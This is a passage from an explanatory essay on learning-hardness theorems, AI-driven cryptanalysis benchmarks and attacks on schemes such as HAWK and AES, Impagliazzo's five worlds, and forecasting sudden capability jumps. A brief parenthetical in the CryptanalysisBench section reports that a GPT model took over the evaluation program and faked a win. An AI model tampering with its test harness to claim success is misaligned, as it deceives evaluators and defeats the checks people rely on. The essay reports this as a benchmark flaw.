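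With tools, program search reached 100 per cent on ten of the 13 tasks. The transformer in the last column classified all its training examples correctly but learned almost nothing that applied to new ones.

Singhal and colleagues also prove a lower bound for gradient descent on parity. If each gradient value has b bits of precision, the number of examples must be at least proportional to √N/2^b, where N is the number of possible secret sets. For a secret set of ten positions among 100, √N is about four million, but with 16-bit gradients the bound is only about 60 examples times an unknown constant. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence of the difficulty than this bound.

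Neither tools nor the ability to write a program was enough on its own. GPT-5-Thinking reached 79 per cent on the ten-position parity when it had tools but had to label new inputs directly. Smaller open models without tools mostly stayed at chance, even when they wrote programs.

### Which kinds of hardness program search avoids

Gradient-specific hardness does not apply to a model that can run code, because it can examine the examples one by one. For a secret parity, it can use Gaussian elimination, which leaves two candidate sets on average after 100 examples. The one with ten positions is then easy to identify. This would also explain why tools made a large difference, because elimination is very long when written out by hand.

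Gradient descent also trained GPT-5-Thinking, but it had to learn general methods such as elimination from text and code, rather than the secret set itself. The model could then apply those methods to data it had never seen. A proof that gradient descent cannot learn a function from labelled examples therefore implies little about a system that was trained by gradient descent and can run programs. Once such a system has found the right program, it can also use the program to produce traces and train another network on them.

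Program search is still subject to hardness results that apply to every efficient algorithm. The language model, its five proposals and the computer that runs them form one procedure, which takes a feasible amount of time and uses only labelled examples, so the sealed-box argument covers it too. A model might correctly propose AES as the source of the labels and write a perfect implementation, but it would still have to find the 128-bit key. Noisy parity, which elimination cannot solve, presents a similar obstacle.

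The failure on SHA-256 has a different cause. The labels look random, so the model had no reason to propose SHA-256 as the function that produced them. The correct program is short, since Python's standard library can compute the function in one line, and checking it against the held-out examples would have confirmed it at once. A program that tried each of the standard hash functions in turn would probably have solved the task.

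The task with the added 47 shows the same dependence on familiar rules. Testing whether a number is prime is a standard exercise, and GPT-5-Thinking recognised the rule from 100 examples. Adding 47 before the test makes the program only a few characters longer, but GPT-5-Thinking's accuracy fell to 80.6 per cent, and that of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 100 to 68.1 per cent. A loop over all constants from 0 to 100 would have found the rule.

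Singhal and colleagues express this dependence as p, the probability that a proposed program is accurate enough. When p is small, the search needs about ln(2/δ)/p proposals to find such a program with probability 1 − δ. This is the same idea as coverage, applied to programs instead of written solutions. Five proposals include an accurate enough program 97 per cent of the time if p is one half, but only 5 per cent if p is 1 in 100. Singhal and colleagues expect p to fall as programs get longer, combine more parts or look less like those the model has seen. More proposals, feedback from failed tests or a better model could partly make up for this.

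For a rule with a secret 128-bit key, p is negligible if the model can only guess the key. A better model could raise p only by finding a weakness in the cipher, which is cryptanalysis.

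## AI cryptanalysis and the assumptions behind the theorems

Premise 5 in the argument from theorem to capability is that the cryptographic assumption is true. Without a proof, cryptographers trust a scheme because many people have looked for an efficient attack and nobody has published one. AI systems are now used to look for attacks too. Unlike the networks that researchers trained directly on cipher outputs, a language model can read a scheme's specification and source code, reason about where it might be weak, and write a program to test the idea.

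If the cryptographic assumption behind a theorem is true, no AI system, however capable, will find an efficient attack, because none exists. If the assumption is false, the theorem does not establish that learning is hard, and an AI system may be the first to show that the assumption fails. An attack that recovers the key from examples is also a learning algorithm, since anyone with the key can predict all further outputs.

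Learning-hardness theorems assume that no attack runs in polynomial time, and a faster attack does not always refute that assumption. An attack that takes 2^(n/2) steps instead of 2ⁿ is much faster, but the number of steps still outgrows every polynomial. It leaves premise 5 intact but weakens premise 4, that the learner has less computing power than an attack needs at the key size in use.

### CryptanalysisBench

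*CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) measures how well language models attack real cryptographic schemes. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which made three of the five models in the main test. Nearly all of the 191 tasks come from NIST competitions to choose cryptographic standards. They include 15 block ciphers, 50 hash functions, 55 lightweight schemes that encrypt messages and detect tampering, and 63 public-key schemes meant to resist quantum computers. Nobody planted the weaknesses in these schemes, and some went unnoticed for years.

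Each task is a game much like the sealed box in the proof about pseudorandom functions. One isolated environment holds the secrets and answers only the queries that the rules allow. The model works in another, with the scheme's source code, and has two hours to write an attack program. A checker then runs this program against fresh secrets. If the goal is the key, the program must output a working key. If the goal is to tell two cases apart, it must be right in at least 17 of 20 rounds, which a guesser achieves about 0.13 per cent of the time. No human has to judge the result. (In an early version, a GPT model took over the program that ran the game and faked a win, which the checker accepted.)

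Practical attacks on 49 of the schemes were already public. Fluri and colleagues found no published practical attack on nearly all of the other 142, so they also tested weaker versions with shorter keys, fewer rounds or other reduced parameters. The table gives the share of schemes that each model broke in at least one of two runs.

| Schemes | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GLM-5.2 |
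|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical attack known | 85.7% | 75.5% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 65.3% |
| Weakened, easy | 35.7% | 19.3% | 17.1% | 22.1% | 14.3% |
| Weakened, medium | 23.6% | 11.4% | 8.6% | 13.6% | 9.3% |
| Weakened, hard | 16.9% | 8.5% | 7.7% | 7.0% | 8.5% |
| No practical attack known, full strength | 8.9% | 7.4% | 6.7% | 5.9% | 4.4% |

Each model broke between 6 and 12 schemes at full strength (last row), and together they broke 14. The models broke ten of these by exploiting programming errors in the reference code, and two more, LIMA and DAGS, by exploiting gaps in the written specification. A correct implementation of a complete specification would have resisted those attacks.

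Only two of the 14, SpoC and KINDI, had a flaw in the design itself. Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 independently found an attack on SpoC, an encryption scheme for small devices, that recovers the full 128-bit key after two queries. Earlier public attacks worked only against weakened versions or, with a great deal of data, against a smaller variant. KINDI is a public-key scheme whose designers left out a standard safeguard because they had a proof that it was unnecessary. Mythos 5 found an attack that recovers the secret key and shows that a lemma in the proof is false. As far as Fluri and colleagues know, both flaws were new.

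Neither attack refutes a hardness assumption. The attack on SpoC exploits how the scheme uses its scrambling function. The attack on KINDI exploits a missing check, which leaves the lattice problem KINDI relies on as hard as before.

Mythos 5 broke 61 schemes in at least one version, weakened or full-strength, and the other models broke between 24 and 37 each. For most schemes, Fluri and colleagues had asked Opus 4.8 to propose the weaker parameters, aiming for attacks that take 2³⁰ to 2⁴⁰ operations at the easy level and 2⁶⁰ to 2⁸⁰ at the hard one. Each model had eight processor cores, which perform roughly 2⁴⁷ operations in two hours. A win at the hard level therefore means that either the model found a better attack than the estimate allowed for or the estimate was wrong. Eight or nine of each model's wins came from mistakes in the scaling, such as a shortened loop that ignored part of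 the message. Mythos 5 broke about eight of the hard versions by genuine cryptanalysis, and the other models broke about one each.

Extra time helped mainly with programming. With sixteen hours instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks, up from 42, and 75 of the others, up from 61. Among the others, it newly solved 57 tasks, and in about 49 of these it had already found the weakness in the shorter run. It broke the additional full-strength schemes mostly by exploiting errors in their code.

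### Recall and rediscovery

A model that breaks a scheme with a published attack may be reproducing that attack from its training data. Fluri and colleagues checked for this by reading the models' working notes. In about 78 per cent of each model's successes on the 49 schemes, the attack exploited the scheme's design rather than a bug in the code, but the notes could not always show whether the model had derived it. Claude models recognised FEAL-4, a cipher from the 1980s, and immediately named the textbook attack. GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 turned the same cipher into equations and used a general solver to find the key. In two other tasks, Mythos 5 wrote that it "shouldn't recall the known attack", so notes that look like a derivation may describe a recalled attack.

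Fluri and colleagues then gave three models descriptions of the published attacks. The number of schemes broken rose from 36 to 45 for Opus 4.8, from 37 to 40 for Sonnet 5 and from 42 to 44 for Mythos 5. In almost half of the tasks they solved with a description available, the models never opened it. For the two stronger models, the difficulty was usually turning a known attack into a working program in the time available.

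AIMer, a Korean signature scheme, is a better test of discovery because the attack on its core function appeared in May 2026, and the reported training data of all the models end in January 2026 or earlier. The attacker sees the function's outputs for one secret under many public settings, and an attack is better if it needs fewer settings. The published paper contains a simple method that needs about 109 settings and a sophisticated one that needs 11 but takes about 33 hours.

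Of six models, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 succeeded with an unlimited number of settings. Mythos 5 and the older Opus 4.7 succeeded with 150 and with 25. None succeeded with 15 or 11, and none found the sophisticated method. But the method that worked with 25 refined the simple one in a way the paper does not describe. Mythos 5 failed with unlimited settings, although it could have ignored all but 25 of them, so luck must play a large part in whether a single run succeeds.

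The models' success has also risen quickly. Sonnet 4.5 broke nine of the 49 schemes, and its successor, Sonnet 4.6, broke 34. Haiku 4.5, a small model, broke none.

### HAWK

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes more ambitious attacks, which Claude Mythos Preview found with little human help. The first targets HAWK, a digital signature scheme (a method of proving who wrote a message). HAWK had reached the third round of a NIST competition after two years of expert review.

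HAWK's security depends on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The attacker knows two lattices that are the same except for a hidden transformation, such as a rotation, and has to find the transformation. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice could reduce the problem to one with at most half as many dimensions. The attack's running time grows exponentially with the dimension, so halving the dimension reduces the running time to roughly its square root. They did not have a symmetry that worked against HAWK, but Mythos Preview found one.

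The table gives the estimated work needed to recover a key before and after. HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version that the designers published as a challenge. The figures for the two larger versions are counts of elementary logic operations and come from Anthropic's announcement on NIST's forum, as reported in The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026).

| Version | Cost before | Cost after |
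|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

The attack on HAWK-256 has improved by a factor of 67 million and now takes under four hours on a 96-core server. Attacking the larger versions is still far from practical, since 2¹⁰⁸ operations would take about ten million years at a billion billion operations per second.

Mythos Preview needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computation. The Anthropic researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and gave mostly organisational advice.

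The attack still takes exponential time, so it changes premise 4 but not premise 5. Doubling HAWK's key size would have restored the old level of security but removed the scheme's main attraction, its small size. According to ITWeb's *The lock that will always be broken*, the designers withdrew HAWK the day after Anthropic's announcement, and NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* lists it as withdrawn.

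### Seven rounds of AES

Anthropic's second result concerns AES-128 reduced to seven of its ten rounds. Fluri and colleagues put the best earlier attacks at roughly 2¹⁶ operations for five rounds, 2⁴⁰ for six and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven. Mythos Preview made one kind of attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster, depending on how running time is measured.

The attack remains impractical because it needs 2¹⁰⁵ messages of the attacker's choice, all encrypted under the same key. Collecting them would take more than a million years at a billion billion encryptions per second.

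Mythos Preview's early output described the task as impossible because AES is the most studied block cipher. A researcher replied with a few messages that asked for new ideas and contained no cryptography. The main idea came three days later. Anthropic then had two researchers spend nearly a month checking the attack, because nobody can run it to see whether it recovers a key.

Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, assessed both results on his blog, Cryptography Engineering. He considers the HAWK attack very meaningful, although it uses no fundamentally new mathematics. Its techniques were well known, and Mythos Preview applied them more thoroughly than people had. He finds the AES result, a modest constant-factor improvement on work from 2013, much less interesting. He is also unsure that the gain is real, since an attack that exists only on paper may turn out slower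 once somebody works out the details.

Anthropic reports preliminary results on other ciphers too. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. Mythos Preview found an attack that needs fewer than 2³⁰ encrypted messages, about a billion, and runs in under an hour on a desktop computer. It also found a practical attack on six of the 32 rounds of Serpent, where earlier work needed more than 2⁷⁰ pairs. It achieved gains of less than a factor of ten on full or weakened versions of Salsa20, Poseidon and SHA-1.

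The gains were larger on HAWK and LEA, which are newer than AES and have had less scrutiny. This would make sense if AI systems mostly find what people could have found with more time. But the sample is small and includes only successes that one company chose to publish.

### McEliece and the lattice standards

Research in the second half of 2026 also raised doubts about the security of two older families of public-key schemes. One is McEliece, which is almost fifty years old and hides messages with error-correcting codes, originally designed to repair damaged data. In August, Saarinen (2026) estimated the computation needed to recover keys for five versions of Classic McEliece, and all five estimates fell below NIST's reference levels. The estimates count only arithmetic. They leave out the work of moving data in and out of memory, and the attacks would need between about 350 terabytes and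 77 petabytes of memory.

AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) reports that the researchers behind an August attack on McEliece acknowledged help from AI in their proof, though it is unclear how much the AI contributed. Within days of a different claim to recover McEliece keys, Apon (2026) calculated in *An Algebraic-Geometry Lower Bound against the ePrint:2026/1747 McEliece Key-Recovery Attack* that the attack would require more than 2¹⁵⁰⁰ operations for the largest version, which is infeasible.

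Also in August, Daniel Simon claimed a polynomial-time quantum algorithm for lattice problems, which would have undermined the standards now replacing RSA. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry soon proved that the algorithm could not work even with a better analysis, according to *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

A more durable result followed on 30 November, when Anthropic released four papers on lattices. One describes a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the NIST standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods once the keys are large enough. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption* reports that unreleased Claude models produced the findings. Independent researchers told NPR (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026)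 that the attack would need at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum bits, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

The new algorithm has the opposite effect to the HAWK attack. At the key sizes in use, it is much slower than existing attacks, so it does not affect premise 4. But it changes the rate at which security grows with key size, which is the kind of claim in premise 5. A group of cryptographers that reviewed the work called its scale "galactic". They expect improvements soon, but consider it an open question whether those improvements could ever threaten the real standards.

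The algorithm applies to structured lattices, whose extra regularity makes keys shorter and computation faster. Anthropic says the result lowers its long-term confidence in structured lattices, while the three other papers raise its confidence in unstructured ones.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

How much AI cryptanalysis matters for learning depends on how many of the theorems' hardness assumptions it breaks. In 1995, the complexity theorist Russell Impagliazzo described five possible worlds that differ in which problems are hard. Nobody knows which one we live in. The last column of the table follows from the learning theorems.

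| World | What is true there | What follows for learning |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP | Every family of polynomial-size circuits is efficiently learnable |
| Heuristica | NP problems can be hard, but typical instances are easy | Efficient prediction works on average, though some cases may stay hard |
| Pessiland | Typical instances of some NP problems are hard, but there are no one-way functions | The same as in Heuristica |
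| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | No efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | As in Minicrypt, and simpler families are hard too if they can compute a secure scheme's decryption rule |

Minicrypt would still have shared-key ciphers, secure hash functions and digital signatures. But two strangers could not agree on a secret while an eavesdropper listened. They would have to meet first or rely on an intermediary that could read their messages.

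In Pessiland, one of Impagliazzo's five worlds, hard problems are common but cryptographers cannot use them. Anyone can generate a typical instance that nobody can solve efficiently, but nobody can efficiently generate such an instance together with its solution. Encryption needs both, because the intended reader must be able to decrypt a message that an eavesdropper cannot.

### What each kind of break would do to the theorems

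Breaking a single scheme makes that scheme's functions easier to learn but does not affect the general theorem. For example, someone who can obtain a billion suitable encryptions can now learn to predict 13-round LEA, which was infeasible before Mythos Preview's attack. Pseudorandom functions still exist if any one-way function does, so a theorist can replace the broken cipher with another. The attack on HAWK, a signature scheme, matters even less for learning. Angluin and Kharitonov's proof that membership queries don't help with learning certain formulae uses digital signatures, but any one-way function is enough to build those.

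A polynomial-time attack on a structured problem such as factoring would do more damage, because the theorems that rely on such problems are about the simplest functions, the ones closest to small neural networks. Such an attack on factoring would remove the basis for Kearns and Valiant's theorem about Boolean formulae and for the theorem of Joshi and colleagues that threshold rules are hard to learn without traces. Such an attack on lattice problems would remove the basis for the proof that intersections of halfspaces are hard to learn, and for the result that correct traces from two thinkers may not help.

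Such an attack would remove the known reason for thinking that formulae and halfspaces are hard to learn. It would not show that they are easy, and another assumption might supply a new reason. The theorem that no efficient algorithm can learn pseudorandom functions would still apply, as would the theorem of Magen and colleagues about a single neuron that reads its own output, because both assume only that one-way functions exist. Those two theorems are more relevant than a theorem about shallow circuits to a large model that can write out long computations or run code.

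The hardware an attack needs also matters. In 1994, Peter Shor found an efficient way to factor large numbers on a quantum computer. Kearns and Valiant's theorem therefore does not cover a learner with a large quantum computer, but it still covers a language model that trains and runs on ordinary chips, provided that factoring is hard for those chips. Most theorems that rest on lattices would likewise still cover such a model after a quantum attack, provided that lattice problems are hard for ordinary chips. The theorem about two thinkers is an exception, because its proof assumes that lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers. However, it uses unstructured lattices, which Anthropic's quantum algorithm does not threaten.

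If no one-way functions existed, none of the cryptographic hardness theorems would apply. The converse theorem of Hirahara and Nanashima implies that there would then be an efficient method for predicting, on average, any data that an efficient program generates, including text encrypted with an unknown key.

Even then, "efficient" would only mean polynomial time, and a running time such as n¹⁰⁰ is useless in practice. Anthropic's quantum algorithm shows how much a theoretical advantage can differ from a practical one. Worst-case learning problems could also stay hard. The proofs that methods using only averages cannot learn parity would still hold, because they don't depend on cryptographic assumptions.

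No list of broken schemes, however long, would prove that one-way functions don't exist, since the next candidate might hold. A proof would need a method that inverts every efficiently computable function. (There is a shortcut in principle. Leonid Levin constructed a single function that is one-way if any function is, so an efficient attack on that one would settle the matter.)

### Which assumptions might survive

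AI Frontiers argues that AI mathematics may break public-key encryption. Cryptographers know of only a few mathematical structures that make such encryption possible, and some have already failed. SIKE, which reached the fourth round of NIST's process for choosing post-quantum standards, was broken in 2022 by an attack that took about an hour on an ordinary computer. Perhaps an eavesdropper can exploit any structure regular enough to let strangers agree on a secret.

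Also, relatively few people look for attacks. The main archive for cryptography papers received about 2,300 submissions in 2025, which suggests a few thousand active researchers, and perhaps a few hundred for any one kind of post-quantum scheme. AI systems could multiply that effort, and they will follow up tedious leads that people would rather skip. Green agrees that nobody can be certain the known public-key problems, even old ones like RSA, have no better attacks, and sees a lot of promise in using AI to look for them.

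AI Frontiers adds that cryptanalysis suits reinforcement learning, because an attack either recovers the key or doesn't, and developers can train models on weakened schemes of increasing difficulty. This argument seems weaker. A program can check an attack only if the attack is fast enough to run. The best known attack on AES takes about 2⁴⁰ operations for six rounds and 2¹⁰⁰ for seven, so a model would get an automatic reward at six rounds but not at seven. Developers can increase the difficulty more gradually with public-key schemes, since RSA numbers come in every size. But a model could get those rewards by using slow methods that are already public, without needing to find a fast one.

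Researchers can verify some theoretical attacks with machine-readable proofs, but Green points out that a person must still check that the formal statement means what it is supposed to. He expects this checking to slow progress on attacks that nobody can run.

One argument that symmetric ciphers, which use shared keys, will remain secure is that they need little structure. Their designers don't have to include a hidden way for the holder of a separate private key to reverse the encryption, so they can combine many steps that scramble the data irregularly. Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer quoted by AI Frontiers, thought that aliens with far better mathematics than ours might break public-key schemes, which are "all number theory", but not symmetric ciphers, which he called "so much nonlinear muddle". Green makes a similar argument and doubts that more hours of machine intelligence will break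 such designs. He says AI systems may eventually make progress with entirely new techniques, but they might also help people design stronger ciphers.

The attacks on LEA and Serpent show that symmetric ciphers are not immune to AI cryptanalysis. But the attack on LEA reaches only 13 of its 24 rounds, and designers who want a larger margin can add rounds while slowing the cipher only modestly. Larger keys would not offer a similar remedy against a polynomial-time factoring method, because they would slow legitimate users almost as much as attackers.

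Published results may also understate what attackers can do. AI Frontiers notes that intelligence agencies have tended to keep secret which ciphers they have broken, and suggests that an AI company that broke public-key encryption might have to do the same. The absence of a published attack is therefore weaker evidence of security for a widely used scheme than for an obscure one.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether the real world is Cryptomania or Minicrypt. According to AI Frontiers, there is a broad consensus that it is one of the two, because so many unrelated ways of scrambling data seem hard to reverse. Even if an AI system broke every public-key scheme in use, the theorem about pseudorandom functions would still hold, because it needs only one secure one-way function.

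## Using hardness results in capability forecasts

Forecasters often predict AI capabilities by plotting how well past models did at a task and extending the trend. A learning-hardness theorem can be a reason to reject such a forecast, but only if all five premises of the argument from theorem to capability hold for that task.

A forecaster first has to state the capability precisely. "AI will break encryption" could mean stealing a password, exploiting a software bug or finding a new attack on a cipher, and hardness results are relevant only to the last. A claim precise enough to assess is "An AI system will recover a 128-bit AES key from messages and their encryptions by 2035."

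### Five questions about a named capability

1. Is a secret key involved? If nobody picked the rule at random from a family that is provably hard to learn, no theorem applies, however obscure the rule is.
2. Do traces exist, or can someone generate them? Written-out steps can make a hard rule learnable, and so can well-chosen examples. If the rule has a key, usually only someone who holds the key can supply either.
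3. Can a program check answers cheaply? If so, search and reinforcement learning may find the steps without a teacher. If each check takes an expert a month, training gets very few rewards.
4. Does the current model ever succeed? Rare successes give training something to reinforce. A success rate of 1 in 1,000 looks like zero on most benchmarks, so the forecaster needs many attempts per problem. After 3,000 failures in a row, one can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000.
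5. What would an attack cost at the actual size? The answer depends on the best known method, the computing power available and how long people have searched for something better.

The table applies these questions to three cases.

| Question | Secure random generator | New signature scheme | Unwritten expert judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret key? | Yes, the seed | Yes, the signing key | No |
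| Traces? | Only if someone leaks internal states | Not of the key, but published attacks on similar schemes exist | Few; experts can try to explain themselves |
| Cheap checks? | Yes | Yes, if the attack is fast enough to run | Only if a recorded outcome settles the matter |
| Any success now? | None known against a sound generator | Yes, on some earlier schemes | Often partial |
| Cost at actual size? | Infeasible by every known method | Uncertain until many people have tried | Mostly the cost of collecting data |

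### Predicting a secure random generator

Linux generates random numbers with the ChaCha cipher and a 256-bit key. The task is to predict the next bit from any amount of earlier output.

A forecaster should expect every future model to predict a secure pseudorandom generator with only 50 per cent accuracy, and to show no gradual improvement. Transformers have learned to predict generators with 16-bit, then 20-bit, then 22-bit states, but those were statistical generators, and extrapolating from them to secure ones would be misleading.

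Cryptographers have spent years looking for attacks on ChaCha, and few of them were thinking about AI training methods. But the hardness theorem implies that any training method that worked would be an attack, so their failures are also evidence against such a method. The best attack that Fluri and colleagues list against 7 of ChaCha's 20 rounds takes about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

Forecasters need to estimate growth in computing power separately. Suppose a developer can now spend 2⁹⁰ operations (about 10²⁷) on one task, this budget doubles every six months, and testing a key takes one operation. The developer could then search all 128-bit keys 19 years from now and all 256-bit keys 83 years from now, if growth could continue that long.

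It seems reasonable to be about 99 per cent confident that no AI system will predict the output of full-strength ChaCha in the next ten years. This forecast doesn't cover careless use of the cipher. If a program uses the clock time in milliseconds as its seed, an attacker who knows the day has only 86.4 million seeds to try, and a model that can run code could try them all quickly.

### Breaking a newly proposed signature scheme

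The theorems help much less with a new signature scheme. If one-way functions exist, then secure signature schemes exist, but this is no evidence that a particular new scheme is secure.

Past competitions are a better starting point. Fluri and colleagues collected 183 candidates, nearly all unsuccessful, from four NIST competitions and found published practical attacks on 47, or about one in four. All 47 except SIKE were eliminated in the first or second round. A scheme that has survived two rounds is therefore much safer than one published last month.

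AI could raise or lower this rate. Models can now find many of the known attacks within hours, so a weak scheme should fail sooner after publication. But designers can also run these models on their own schemes before submitting them, as Fluri and colleagues suggest, which would remove some weak candidates.

Progress against weakened versions of a cipher is hard to extrapolate, because adding one more round can vastly increase the computation an attack needs, as happens with AES. The number of rounds attacked can also make a cipher look closer to broken than it is. For PRESENT, a cipher with an 80-bit key, the best attack listed by Fluri and colleagues covers 29 of 31 rounds, but it takes almost half as long as trying every key and needs the encryptions of about 95 per cent of all possible message blocks.

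For a typical new scheme, a forecaster might start with a one-in-four chance of a practical attack within a few years. The forecaster should raise that estimate if the scheme relies on a mathematical problem that few people have studied, and lower it if the scheme uses only a well-tested hash function and has a proof that forging a signature would require breaking the hash. Such a proof makes evidence for the hash function's security count as evidence for the scheme's, much as evidence for ChaCha's security supports the claim that some learning tasks are hard.

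Trend extrapolation is more useful for forecasting practical attacks than for the random generator, because developers can measure progress on these attacks. Theoretical attacks, such as the one on the larger versions of HAWK, need a separate forecast because they can end a scheme's chances of adoption without recovering a key.

### Learning a judgement that nobody wrote down

Suppose an experienced nurse can often tell that a patient will get worse within hours but can't fully explain how. Hospital records contain measurements and outcomes but not the steps of her reasoning, so training a model on them resembles end-to-end supervision. Even simple threshold rules can be infeasible to learn under such supervision. But the proof of that result uses threshold rules that hide a cipher's key, and there is no reason to think that the nurse's judgement hides one.

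Her skill is evidence that the rule is learnable. If she sees ten patients a shift and works 200 shifts a year, she sees 40,000 cases in twenty years, and a large hospital system has records of many more. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she also had teachers and could see and touch the patients.

The more likely obstacle is missing information. If a nurse notices the colour of a patient's skin and nobody records it, a model trained on the records can't use it. Outcomes can also mislead. If the nurse calls a doctor and the patient recovers, her worry may look unfounded in the record.

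Some kinds of judgement have much more useful data than others. In the essay *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern Branwen can't imagine a human beating PlaNet, a network that works out where a photograph was taken. Many cameras save the location with each picture, so correct answers are plentiful. By contrast, a scientist's prediction that a research project will prove important can take decades to check.

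The theorems add almost nothing to a forecast of this kind. If outcomes are plentiful and models are already improving, a forecaster can be fairly confident that the models will match the expert within a few years. If outcomes are rare or experts dispute them, neither the theorems nor the trend supports a confident forecast in either direction.

### Why learning can look like failure

Even when a model can learn a rule, its measured performance may not improve until training is almost complete. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of network on parities of two to four secret positions among 10 to 30 bits. All 15 main configurations could learn these parities within 100,000 steps, although not in every run. In most configurations, the error stayed near one half for a long time and then fell rapidly.

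Two results suggest that the networks were not simply guessing until they got lucky. Random guessing sometimes succeeds early, but in a million runs of one experiment, none finished much sooner than the median. The time a network needed also depended mainly on its initial weights, and much less on which random examples it saw.

Barak and colleagues explain the sudden drop with a simplified network. It divides the input into k groups, each with one secret bit, computes a weighted sum of the bits in each group, and multiplies the k sums together. Suppose all weights start at 1, and let v be the weight on each secret bit. The gradient for one secret weight is proportional to the product of the other k − 1, so that

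dv/dt = v^(k−1).

On average, the weights on the other bits don't change. For k = 4, the solution is v = 1/√(1 − 2t), which grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at t = 1/2. The network's answers improve only once the secret bits start to outweigh the others in their groups. With four groups of 100 bits, the equation gives the following values.

| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each secret bit | Error |
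|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 75% | 2 | 49.97% |
| 96% | 5 | 49% |
| 99% | 10 | 39% |
| 99.9% | 32 | 0.3% |

The error barely changes for 96 per cent of the training time, although the secret weights grow fivefold. Barak and colleagues prove that, with k secret bits and m bits in each group, the share of training time left once the error reaches 49 per cent is at most on the order of m^(1−k/2). The drop therefore becomes more sudden as the number of secret bits or the size of the groups increases.

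In ordinary networks, the largest change in any weight from its initial value also grew steadily while the loss stayed flat. Anyone can use this measure to track the progress without knowing the secret positions.

A flat curve, like the one from the failed training run on the 20-bit generator, may therefore hide progress, but that progress can be far too slow to matter. In these experiments, training time grew roughly as a power of the input length, and the exponent increased with the number of secret positions. For longer inputs, training time grew faster than the results on short inputs had suggested, so extrapolating from small problems would have underestimated it.

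### Jumps in language models

Barak and colleagues leave open whether tasks such as language and programming contain subproblems like parity. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they do. The experiments used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, at five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Each size had ten training runs that differed in their random starting point. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers.

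The ability appeared abruptly, at very different times in different runs. Some smaller models never acquired it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did. The jump coincided with changes in the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that select which earlier tokens to use. When the researchers copied the attention patterns of 16 heads into the checkpoint saved just before the jump, that checkpoint showed most of the ability.

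Baherwani and colleagues then trained transformers on a task in which each output bit was the parity of a few input bits at secret positions. With 16 input bits and three secret positions per output, the networks learned the outputs in sudden steps. With 32 input bits and a medium number of secret positions, they failed. When the researchers biased the attention heads towards the correct positions, networks learned the 16-bit task smoothly and almost at once. The difficulty was in finding which inputs mattered, as it is in learning parities.

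Randomness between runs can also make a trend look smoother or more abrupt than it is. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models trained on the same task tend to split into a group that does well and a group that does badly. Suppose the share that does well rises from 10 to 50 to 90 per cent as models get larger. The average over many runs then rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model of each size will probably see a jump.

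Some jumps in measured capability come from the scoring method. If a model must get all ten digits of an answer right, raising its accuracy per digit from 70 to 90 to 99 per cent raises its score from 3 to 35 to 90 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) attributes many reported jumps partly to effects like this, but says that others reflect real transitions in learning. It describes whether small-scale experiments can predict where such transitions occur as still an open problem.

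### Forecasting a jump from inside the model

Internal measurements can sometimes give advance warning that a model is about to acquire a capability. In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small transformers that differed only in their random starting points. The study forecast the emergence of induction, the ability to predict B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. Researchers already knew that a head attending to the previous token forms before this ability does.

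The time this head formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the 30 models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. It gave a median warning of 975 training steps, about 15 per cent of the run. A rule based on the training loss ranked the models equally well but gave a median warning of only 50 steps, by which time the jump was already under way.

Howe fixed the forecasting rule in advance and tested it on two new sets of ten models. The predicted intervals, each 300 steps wide, contained the actual time of the jump for all ten models in one set and nine in the other. The delay between the warning and the jump was not constant under all conditions, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. But over 80 runs, the warning typically came about 84 per cent of the way to the jump, so a warning at step 5,000 would predict a jump at around step 5,900.

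A forecaster also needs to know how often the warning is a false alarm. To test this, Howe trained models that could not acquire the ability, for example because their data contained no repetition. At first there were no false alarms. But in an artificial language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, the warning appeared in all ten models that could never learn induction. Howe eliminated these false alarms by also requiring an early change in behaviour.

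Howe's method depends on knowing which internal change comes before the ability, and for most capabilities nobody knows this. Another measure, which needed no labels, seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning in a different experiment but failed when Howe tested it on new runs. The successful tests also used small models, so they are limited evidence about frontier systems.

### Does complexity limit advanced AI?

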